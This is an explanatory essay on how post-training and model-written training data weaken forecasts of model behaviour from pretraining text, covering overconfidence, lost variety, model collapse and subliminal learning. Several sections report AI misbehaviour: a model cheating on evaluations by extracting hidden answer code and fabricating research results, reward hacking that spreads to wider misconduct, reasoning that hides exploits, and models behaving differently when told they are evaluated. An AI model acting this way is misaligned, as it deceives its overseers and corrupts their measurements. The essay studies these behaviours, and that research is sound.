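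In another experiment, the researchers showed each model a question with an answer filled in, either in the assistant's turn or in the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Models were more confident when the answer seemed to be their own, by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on how the researchers asked. Because the answers were identical, the difference must have come from who appeared to give them.

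In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five pairs of base and finished models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 22,267 open trivia questions, where a model has to produce a name or a fact. They counted the wrong answers to which a model gave at least 95% confidence. The base models made between 38 and 104 such errors each, and the finished models between 560 and 2,061. That is 10 to 35 times as many, but these ratios are unstable because the base models made so few errors. In a second experiment, the base version of Qwen3-8B made 92 confident errors instead of 50, and its ratio fell from 35 to 10.

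The second experiment also gave finished models the same bare prompt as the base models. The table shows the number of confident errors.

| Model | Base model | Finished model, bare prompt | Finished model, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the parameters account for most of the overconfidence. But removing the chat format eliminates 49% of the increase in overconfidence for Mistral, 66% for Qwen and 85% for Llama, so their counts barely support that conclusion for Mistral and don't support it for the other two. Whether the cause is the parameters or the chat format matters less for predicting the overconfidence than for fixing it, because a model learns how to behave in the chat format during post-training.

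### Which kind of training does the damage

Base models should be calibrated because of the loss they are trained on, and supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss. Preference training and reinforcement learning do not, so Nakkiran and colleagues expected mainly these stages to harm calibration. They compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated, while the version that also had preference training was markedly overconfident. Huang and colleagues partly attribute overconfidence to supervised fine-tuning too. In the Llama models they followed from stage to stage, supervised fine-tuning narrowed the choice of first token, and preference training then widened the chosen answer's lead over the alternatives, whether or not that answer was right.

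If post-training sharpened all of a model's probabilities in the same way, forecasters could undo it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports such a case. An early assistant trained by reinforcement learning looked badly calibrated, but a single temperature adjustment largely fixed this on several tests. Temperature T replaces each probability q with q^(1/T) and rescales the results to sum to one. The paper used T = 2.5. If training had sharpened a 70% chance of "heads" into 89%, that setting would bring it back to 70%. The model still had the frequencies it learned from text, and a forecaster needed only the temperature to recover them.

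More recent finished models may also have lost a useful sign of error, disagreement between sampled answers. Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each question that a finished model had got confidently wrong, and in 68% of cases the same false answer came back repeatedly. Wrong answers showed more disagreement than right ones 78% of the time in base models, but only 51% of the time in finished models, which is close to chance. A single temperature setting is unlikely to restore this signal.

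### Variety in open-ended answers

A base model asked repeatedly for a story will write very different ones, as the many people who wrote its training text would. Finished models give much more similar answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how variety changes during post-training, using 13 versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters. For each prompt in 15 sets of tasks, they sampled 16 answers and calculated how far apart the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 0 means identical. The average was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the finished reasoning model and 0.11 for the finished model that answers directly. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

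| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Direct answers | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Reinforcement learning caused little of the loss of variety. Most of the reasoning model's loss came from fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models. The direct-answer model started from that narrowed version and regained some variety from examples with more sources. A forecaster could therefore have predicted much of the narrowing by reading the fine-tuning examples, but not by reading the far larger pretraining corpus. On grade-school mathematics, however, reinforcement learning reduced the direct-answer model's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

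Some of the lost variety does not matter, because a base model's answers differ partly by being wrong in different ways. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83% of the narrowing remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on a set of programming problems. Stories have no correct answer, yet their variety in meaning fell from 0.54 for the base model to about 0.20 for the finished models, whose stories a judging model rated above the base model's more than 97% of the time. The reasoning model's vocabulary became more varied on the same task, so measuring vocabulary alone would have missed the narrowing in meaning.

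Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger finished models wrote less varied ones. They had Llama and Qwen models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters write stories beginning "Once upon a time", then measured how much the stories varied in eight respects, such as setting and the main character's name. Asking a finished model for ideas first, or for several different stories at once, made its stories more varied, but still less varied than a base model's.

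Their explanation separates what a response is about from how the model words it. If z is the subject and y the response to prompt x, then

P(y|x) = Σ P(z|x) P(y|x, z).

Developers want post-training to improve how well the model writes on whatever subject it has picked. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes which subjects it picks, replacing the wide range in the pretraining text with the narrow range in the examples. Larger models fit the examples more closely and so become narrower. In line with this, adding more examples reduced variety further. When Springer and colleagues labelled documents by subject during pretraining and kept fine-tuning from altering how the model chose labels, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the gap on stories. The pretraining text can therefore still predict what a finished model writes about, if developers preserve how the model chooses subjects.

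Researchers disagree about how uniform finished models are in absolute terms. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that different models converge on much the same answers to open-ended questions. Its main example was requests for a metaphor about time, where it reported that the responses fell into two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed the responses in several ways and did not find two clusters. They also object that the original paper compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, a standard by which any two answers to one prompt will look similar. They still found some excess similarity under a stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the larger claim is true. Their criticism doesn't apply to the Olmo and story results, which compare base and finished models on the same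 prompts.

### Cheating on tests

Reward hacking has more serious consequences than overconfidence or dull stories. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies as cheating. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

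| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. In its documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI also acknowledges cases of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results, according to the trade magazine R&D World.

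People cheat on tests and programmers take shortcuts, so a model trained on their writing is certainly capable of cheating. But we can't tell from the text how often a particular model will do it. METR adds that the rate can depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions as well as the model's own tendencies, so it is hard to predict from a corpus alone.

### Does cheating spread?

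In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack rewards in the company's own coding environments also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, much as models fine-tuned on insecure code had. Because outsiders don't have those environments or Claude's parameters, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. They published the results in March 2026 in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

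Researchers used reinforcement learning to train four models on programming problems whose automatic tests had three known flaws. In one version, the prompt described the flaws and told the model not to exploit them. All four models learned to exploit them anyway, for most settings of the KL penalty. In the other version, the prompt contained no hints, but the models had first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the flaws.

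The second version separates the influence of text from that of reward. After training on the documents, models mentioned the specific flaws in 25% to 30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, up from 0% to 7%. They still almost never exploited the flaws without a hint. Reinforcement learning then made both OLMo models exploit them reliably, but the two GPT-OSS models never learned to. The documents had taught all four models about the flaws, but whether a model came to exploit them habitually depended on the model and on what happened during reinforcement learning.

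The models' other misconduct was much less consistent than their cheating. After training the smaller OLMo model on the documents, Golechha and colleagues trained it further in two separate runs. On a test called Frame Colleague, it misbehaved in 65% of cases in one run and 39% in the other. On general questions designed to reveal malice, the rates were only 2.5% and 3.5%. A comparison model given the same training with the flaws repaired also became slightly more prone to misconduct, so part of the smaller model's increase may be unrelated to cheating. The increase was clearer in the larger OLMo model.

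Training on the documents alone, before any reward, significantly raised the overall misconduct score of the larger OLMo model and the largest GPT-OSS model, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen no such effect. The documents contained little discussion of whether reward hacking is a sign of bad character. The result is evidence that the training text helps predict behaviour, although two of the four models showed no change.

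### The wording of reasoning traces

The reasoning a model writes before answering can drift away from ordinary language, which may make it harder to learn from that reasoning why the model cheats. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported unusual wording in reasoning traces after heavy reinforcement learning.

Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning on final answers does not train a model to write as people do. A strange phrase isn't penalised if the answer is right, and a phrase that happens to appear in successful attempts can become more common, as mentions of goblins did. Developers also have a good reason not to correct the reasoning traces, so the wording can drift. METR praises OpenAI for not training against the reasoning, because doing so would put pressure on a model to conceal its intentions.

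In the experiments on open models, Golechha and colleagues tracked gibberish in the output during training. They also found that an existing misconduct test had sometimes classified garbled reasoning as strategic, so they replaced its judge with one that scores confusion as harmless. A reader who assumes that every odd phrase has a meaning may likewise see intentions that aren't there.

Reasoning that reads like ordinary text can also mislead. Some models trained with a KL penalty, which keeps a model's text close to what it would have written at the start of training, wrote reasoning that looked like an honest attempt at the problem and then exploited a flaw. Models trained without the penalty more often mentioned the flaw they were about to use. The comparison covered only a few runs and did not establish the cause. If the effect is real, keeping the reasoning similar to human text can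 make it a worse guide to what the model does.

Researchers could measure the drift by having the original base model assign probabilities to reasoning traces from several points in reinforcement training. If the probabilities fell steadily, that would mean the wording was moving away from the pretraining text. They could also test whether a strange phrase affects the model's answers by replacing it with a plain one.

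### A cheater's character or the pursuit of a score?

On the persona view, a model that learns to cheat updates its picture of the Assistant. Golechha and colleagues describe this as a shift from a model that does bad things to a bad model. Human text would then still help a forecaster, who could ask what else people who cheat tend to do. On the other view, reinforcement learning teaches the model to look for whatever raises its score. Such a model might behave well when it isn't being scored, and a forecaster would learn more from studying the scoring program than the corpus.

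The open-model results suggest a third possibility, that the models memorised three tricks. One reader of the post deleted a published model's reasoning before it answered, and the model still exploited the flaw in all 20 attempts. Golechha and colleagues suspect that memorising was the easiest solution because there were so few flaws, and that teaching a model to pursue reward in general would take many varied flaws.

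The three explanations make different predictions.

| Situation | Cheater's character | Pursuit of score | Memorised trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training, the prompt says that exploiting flaws is acceptable | Less misconduct elsewhere | Little change | Little change |
| A new task has a flaw of an unfamiliar kind | May exploit it | Searches for it and exploits it | Misses it |
| Misconduct would lower the score | Sometimes misbehaves | Behaves well | Behaves well |
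| Ordinary conversation with no score | More dishonest or hostile | Much as before | Much as before |

Evidence on the first row conflicts. The inoculation prompts in *Shallow Beliefs* limited wider misconduct, as the persona view predicts. Golechha and colleagues tried six prompts on the smaller OLMo model and found the opposite on two tests, where misconduct was highest after training with inoculation prompts. They call this result unclear, and it comes from one small model trained with a KL penalty that may itself have reduced the spread of misconduct.

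Measurements inside a model might detect a change of character before it affects behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which identified the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, also fine-tuned that model on examples of reward hacking. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers on the main test, but its toxic persona feature was noticeably more active than in a comparison model. This favours the persona view, although the model learned hacking from examples rather than discovering it while pursuing a reward.

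A mixture is also possible. Golechha and colleagues suggest that the more general a model's reward-seeking becomes, the more likely it is to affect the model's picture of its own character. To test this, researchers could train copies of one model on 3, 30 or 300 flaws, with and without permission to exploit them, and run the tests in all four rows of the table on each copy. They would have to disguise the tests, because in a small trial on the larger OLMo model, telling the model in the prompt that it was being evaluated reduced misconduct more than telling it to act ethically did.

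## What happens when models learn from text written by models?

The goblin habit in OpenAI's models reached a later model partly through example responses that earlier models had written. Models now write a large share of the text that other models learn from, even in pretraining. A match between a model and its training text is therefore weaker evidence about people, and how much weaker depends on how the model-written text got into the training data.

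### Four routes into training

Developers produce some of this text specifically for pretraining, usually by having a model rewrite existing web pages, for example as encyclopedia articles or as questions and answers. If s is a source page and y a rewritten version, the new text has the distribution

P(y) = Σ P(s) P(y|s).

When a model rewrites existing pages for use as training data, it supplies the wording, but people wrote most of the pages and developers chose which to include. If a model instead writes a textbook chapter from a few keywords, it supplies most of the content too.

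Developers also train models on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. The student model learns a finished assistant's distribution of answers to the questions the developer chose. Distillation happens both during and after pretraining. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a pretraining set with questions and step-by-step solutions generated by Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Karouzos and colleagues traced most of one Olmo model's loss of variety to worked solutions that two other models had written.

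A model can also learn from a selection of its own outputs. If the model gives response y with probability q(y), and the selection keeps that response with probability a(y), the distribution of the new training text is proportional to q(y)a(y). For example, a word might appear in 1% of responses, and the selection might be twice as likely to keep a response with the word as one without it. If each new model matches its training text exactly, the word appears in about 2% of responses after one round and 24% after five, so the final rate comes mainly from the selection rule.

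AI text from the web mixes many models' responses to unrecorded prompts and includes only what someone chose to publish. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) analyses this situation mathematically, assuming that the training set keeps growing and that nobody can be certain where any single example came from.

### How much synthetic text do developers use?

The K2 team's 10 trillion synthetic tokens are not unusual. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for the Trinity models: about 6.5 trillion by rephrasing web pages, 1 trillion in other languages and 0.8 trillion of code. The largest model trained on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a mixture of 20 trillion. If all the synthetic text went into that mixture, it made up about 40% of the training text, though the amount used in training may differ from the amount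 generated.

NVIDIA had a Qwen3 model, made by Alibaba, rewrite pages of fairly good quality from 110 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. This produced 2.1 trillion new tokens, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). NVIDIA publishes much of its pretraining data, and other developers rely on it heavily:

- About 70% of the 12.5 trillion tokens in the corpus described in *Motif 3* (2026) come from NVIDIA's Nemotron data.
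- The corpus in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) has 8.2 trillion tokens. Its updated English web text comes mainly from the same source, and its new synthetic text from stronger open models and the developer's own.
- *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes repeating NVIDIA's synthetic and highest-quality text several times while leaving out the medium-quality web pages.

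NVIDIA's data also include ordinary web pages, so these figures aren't shares of model-written text. But they show how a habit of one Qwen3 model could spread to models from several unrelated developers. The synthetic text covers more than facts and code. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists pretraining data designed to improve performance on moral scenarios.

*It's All Training* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which models were trained entirely on synthetic text. The French company Pleias and its academic partners expanded 58,698 Wikipedia articles and some smaller sources into almost 80 billion tokens, and used no supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning afterwards. When they prompted one large model for questions about the articles, the phrasing varied little, so they trained a separate model to write questions and drew each question's type, difficulty and style at random from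 distributions they chose.

They also decided that 20% of these questions should lead to a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because otherwise the models would learn to always answer. That percentage is a better guide than the text of Wikipedia to how often these models decline to answer. The source articles still matter for knowledge, since the models recalled facts from them well but lagged on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web.

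### How much of the web is AI text?

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of crawlable pages contained text generated or edited by AI in August 2026, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. They analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, going back to January 2019. To detect AI text, they ran Open Pangram, a classifier trained on labelled examples, on every page. On pages with English text, they also used Binoculars, which measures how predictable the text is to language models.

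Both detectors make mistakes, so the share of pages they flag is not the share that contains AI text. Suppose that a detector catches a share s of AI pages and wrongly flags a share a of human ones. If θ is the true share of AI pages, the detector flags f = θs + (1 − θ)a, and so

θ = (f − a)/(s − a).

With s = 80%, a = 3% and f = 20%, the true share is 22%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, in which error rates vary by detector and language, and the false-alarm rate also varies by kind of page. They estimated the false-alarm rate partly from pages collected before 2022, when hardly any contained AI text, and the miss rate from labelled benchmarks. The narrow interval therefore depends on how well those benchmarks represent the AI text now on the web.

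The share of AI text on the web rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. In August 2026 it was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com domains and about 6% on .edu and .gov domains. AI text was also more common on sites that few other sites link to.

The share of AI text in a model's web training data may differ from 24%. That figure includes pages that AI only edited, and developers filter pages and repeat the ones they prefer. They also combine many years of snapshots, which dilutes recent AI text with older pages.

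### Model collapse

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models can lose the variety of the original data, starting with the rarest cases. They called this model collapse. It can happen even when every step follows standard practice, as an example with a normal distribution shows.

Start with a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Draw n samples, fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, draw n samples from that, and so on. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean x̄, which equals

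(1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)² − (x̄ − μ)².

The first term has an expected value of σ² and the second of σ²/n, so the expected variance after one fit is σ²(1 − 1/n). With 100 samples, the expected variance falls by 1% in each generation, and after 100 generations it is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original. A few chains whose variance drifts upwards raise this average, so a typical chain ends lower, at about 13%.

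Rare text can disappear when models train on other models' output. If 1% of documents express a view, a random sample of 100 documents has a 37% chance of containing none of them. A model that only reproduces what is in that sample will then never express the view, and neither will models trained only on its output. Real language models lose rare material less abruptly, because they give every token some probability.

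### Adding new data to the old

In the example, each generation discards the data from the one before. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied what happens when new data are added to the old instead. They showed mathematically that, for a sequence of linear models, the error on new test cases grows in proportion to the number of generations when synthetic data replace the old data, but stays below a fixed and fairly small limit when data accumulate.

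The normal distribution behaves in the same way. Suppose that each generation adds 100 samples from the latest fit to a growing pool and fits the next distribution to the whole pool. In generation k, the new samples make up only 1/k of the pool, so they move its mean by 1/k as much as they would if they replaced the old samples. The expected fraction of variance lost scales with the square of that movement, so it is 1/(100k²) instead of 1/100. These losses shrink so quickly that the expected variance stays above 98% of the original, however many generations follow.

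The original data make up only 1% of this pool after 100 generations. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) also points out that the share of real data falls towards zero as data accumulate. It adds that keeping this share above some minimum is enough to avoid collapse but is not necessary.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion by assuming that the synthetic data contain a systematic error as well as random noise. If 10% of the data are wrong by an amount c in the same direction, a fitted average will be wrong by 0.1c, however much of the same mixture one collects. The paper proves a similar result for linear models, where more data stop helping unless the share of low-quality synthetic data shrinks towards zero. This is compatible with the earlier result, since an error can stay below a limit without approaching zero.

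### What happens in realistic mixtures

For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of web text, synthetic text or a mixture of the two. They measured loss on held-out text, most of it from the Pile, which was collected before AI text was common. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased pages and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times as fast as models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text.

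Textbook-style material written from outlines did worse. Compared with web text, it led to notably higher loss when used alone, and a mixture with two-thirds of it was also worse. A mixture with one-third overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens. The difference is consistent with the idea that rewriting preserves much of the human distribution of subjects, whereas a model writing new chapters has to supply its own. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of collapse with rephrased text, but with textbooks they did see the pattern that collapse predicts. They tested only one generation, so the results don't show whether small declines in performance would add up over many.

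They also found that unfiltered web text had the word frequencies closest to those of the test text but did not give the best results. Kim and colleagues found that a closer match went with higher accuracy, but they were comparing web corpora with one another. Word counts may be less useful for comparing web pages with rewritten versions of them.

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) provides evidence from medicine on repeated training, including a test of models that write radiology reports over four generations. Adding real data slowed the decline, but adding more synthetic data did not stop it. With medical images, filtering the synthetic data for quality worked better than unfiltered mixing, even when only 25% of the data were real. Filtering also makes forecasting harder because it changes which outputs are common, so forecasters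 have to know which outputs the filter tends to keep to predict what the next model will do.

### A preference carried by numbers

Someone who compared enough of the text would see all of these changes. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning, in which the text seems unrelated to what the model learns from it.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any reply that was not a correctly formatted list of numbers and fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the rest. The student started from the same model as the teacher but never saw the instruction about the animal. A control student learned from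 numbers produced without such an instruction.

The students often came to prefer the teacher's animal. The effect was stronger for politicians. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that preferred those animals, and a model called Ministral showed almost no effect. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) similarly reports meaningful transfer in only one of four models.

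### Why a shared starting model helps

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the shared starting point. In simplified form, let Δ be the small change in parameters that turned the starting model into the teacher. Let J be the matrix of slopes that shows how the model's outputs on the number prompts change with its parameters. On these prompts, the teacher's outputs differ from the starting model's by about JΔ. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. To see whether this step points towards the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

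Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. This guarantee no longer holds if the student starts from different parameters, because its J is then different. Even with a shared start, the argument doesn't determine how much any particular trait will change, so the elephant results are consistent with it. A teacher that was only given an instruction about an animal has the same parameters as the starting model, so the argument applies to it only by analogy.

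A starting point shared by teacher and student makes a large difference, but it isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned small Pythia base models to prefer an animal and used them as teachers. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control, and the median increase when it did.

| What teacher and student shared | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
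|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial parameters, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The result also depends on how the student is trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect comes from LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small added component. They found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and largely disappeared when the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, differed between training and testing.

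*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim that subliminal learning is specific to LoRA. After training on about 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time with the smallest LoRA component, and 3% of the time when all its parameters were trained. But penalties that kept a student close to its starting point also strengthened the effect, and students with all parameters trained acquired the preference too when given far more sequences. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer without LoRA. The effect is therefore real but sensitive to ordinary training choices, and its size in a commercial pipeline is hard to guess from these experiments.

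### Could anyone have predicted it from the text?

A person reading the numbers would see nothing about cats or Donald Trump. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to distinguish an animal-loving teacher model's sequences from control sequences, and it scored only 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The signal must still be in the data. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a teacher's sequences, then built new sequences by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A slight shift in frequencies is hard to detect in one sequence but can add up over 10,000. Someone comparing the numbers with a control set might therefore notice that they were unusual, but would have no reason to connect them with an animal.

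That connection exists only through the model. Feng and colleagues note that a teacher's outputs are, on average, more probable with the hidden instruction than without it. A forecaster who had the starting model and suspected a love of owls could add an instruction to love owls, calculate the probability of the numbers, and compare it with their probability under other instructions. This would be a forecast from the training text, but it would require the right model and a list of traits to test.

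In a related method, the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies its probabilities for each next token, so a reader can learn even less about the teacher from the text. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears still passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models trained this way. Part of the signal was easy to interpret, because the teacher gave animal names higher probabilities. When the researchers used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, excluding those names from the loss sharply reduced the effect.

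### Earlier assistants as templates

Other traits pass from one assistant to the next through text that visibly shows them. In 2021, Askell and colleagues turned a base model into a simple assistant by starting its prompt with fourteen sample conversations. Pretraining text now contains so much writing by and about assistants that a model has already been trained on many examples of them before its developer begins post-training.

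The name a model gives itself is the easiest inherited trait to check. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models tested (27%) claimed to come from another developer, most often OpenAI. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) had already described models that misnamed themselves, directed users to another company's documentation or claimed another model's abilities.

When a model calls itself by another assistant's name, the name alone doesn't show how the model learned it. The developer may have trained the model on that assistant's answers without removing the name, or the model may have learned from the web that an AI assistant usually introduces itself as ChatGPT. On the persona view, learning from the web is enough to explain the mistake, because the name is the most likely one for this kind of character. Manners such as apologising or refusing in a certain tone could come from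 the same sources, but they are harder to trace because they don't identify a particular assistant.

Descriptions of a particular model can also shape its behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained Llama Nemotron on documents that described it as adding type hints to Python code only during evaluations. The model then did so when the prompt stated or implied that it was being evaluated. Published accounts of how assistants behave in tests might therefore influence later assistants, as the synthetic stories about AI did. Developers can use the same effect to correct a model's identity. Some of the 130 extra documents in the Pleias corpus describe the model itself.

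### Does a wider definition save the forecast?

One response is to count everything a model trains on as its training text, whoever wrote it. The argument from the loss doesn't depend on human authors, so it still applies. A developer who designs a synthetic corpus may forecast the model's behavior better than one who collects web pages, because the first developer sets many of the frequencies in the text.

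The repertoire claim becomes much weaker if text written by other models can count as precedent. Suppose one model learns a strange habit through reinforcement learning, and a second model picks it up by training on the first model's answers. The second model's habit has a precedent in its training text, even though no person ever had the habit. Counting this as a success for the claim still leaves the first model's habit, which the human text did not predict. To keep the claim testable, a forecaster has to say whether a precedent set by another model counts.

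Model-written text is also a poor record of people. If 70% of a synthetic corpus repeats a misconception, the cause may be one prompt or one generator, so this is weaker evidence of how common the misconception is than if 70% of human authors had repeated it. Asking what else a person with a certain habit would do also helps forecasters less when the habit came from another model's rewards and filters.

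Model-written text can also make simple counts misleading. Kalai and colleagues used the share of facts that appear exactly once to estimate how many facts a corpus lacks. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear once, and a developer has a model rewrite every document five times. No birthday then appears only once, so the estimated minimum error falls to zero. The rewriting may help a model remember the birthdays it has read, but it adds no missing birthdays. Counting original sources instead of documents would fix the estimate, but that requires a record of each rewritten document's source.

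## Does the forecast weaken as less of training is human text?

A model that trains on another model's writing is still predicting text, so a forecaster who has the documents can still count what is in them. Reinforcement learning has no such documents, because the model writes its own attempts and the developer supplies only tasks and scores. As reinforcement learning makes up more of training, pretraining data could predict the finished model's behavior less well.

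### How much post-training has grown

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' parameters, increased post-training more than 50-fold relative to pretraining between two models released a year apart. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million GPU hours (hours of work by one chip) for training. Post-training took 5,000 of those hours, about 0.2% of the time spent on pretraining. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company says post-training cost more than 10% as much as pretraining. It argues that open models had done badly on hard tasks partly because their developers spent too little on post-training.

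Other figures are harder to compare. Ettinger and colleagues' timings for their largest Olmo 3 model give a ratio of 19%, but the stages may have used different numbers of chips. The highest figure comes second-hand from *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing blog post by Digital Applied. According to the post, Cursor disclosed that it used more computing on reinforcement learning for its coding model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base model. The post's conclusion is that the same is now true at leading laboratories generally, but one coding model is not enough evidence for that.

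| Model | Post-training relative to pretraining | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | GPU hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | more than 10% | computing budget |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 19% | days, with midtraining counted as pretraining |
| Composer 1.5 | more than 100% | computing, reported second-hand |

Figures for a single model can also leave out reinforcement learning that shaped it indirectly. DeepSeek-V3 learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning, and the 5,000 hours apparently exclude R1's own training. For V3.2, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search, then used them to generate training data for the final model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) instead describes training the final model to match the specialists' next-token probabilities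 on responses it generated itself. A model can therefore acquire habits that reinforcement learning produced in other models, even if its own last stage of training is distillation.

Companies that keep their models private rarely disclose how they divide their computing. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, published by the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the estimates are 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The estimates combine pretraining and post-training, so they don't show how much of the final runs' computing went to reinforcement learning.

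*RL environments and RL for science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training accounted for 18 months of improvement. If so, a forecast from the pretraining corpus alone would have been the same for all of those models. However, the claim doesn't come from OpenAI, and models with the same base can still differ in midtraining.

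### Shares of computing, tokens and change

Even the exact share of computing used for reinforcement learning would not show how much of a model's behaviour comes from it. The share of cost also differs from the share of computing, because chips are often idle while a model generates its attempts. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their top speed in pretraining, but 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning (their appendix gives 1% to 10%). If the speeds are 25% and 5%, each calculation costs five times as much in reinforcement learning as in pretraining. A reinforcement learning run with a tenth as many calculations as pretraining then costs half as much as pretraining.

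A training stage's share of tokens doesn't measure how much information it gives the model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict every token, while in reinforcement learning it may write 10,000 tokens and receive a single score. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, and on average only 0.08 bits if the model passes 1% of the time. This makes reinforcement learning an inefficient way to teach facts. But choosing one of 100 possible ways of behaving takes less than seven bits, so in principle a small amount of reinforcement learning could determine how an assistant behaves.

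Changes in the model's parameters are no better a guide. Some researchers have found that reinforcement learning concentrates its updates in a fairly small part of a network. But as Li and colleagues argued in their objection to influence functions, we can't tell how much behaviour has changed from the size of a change in parameters.

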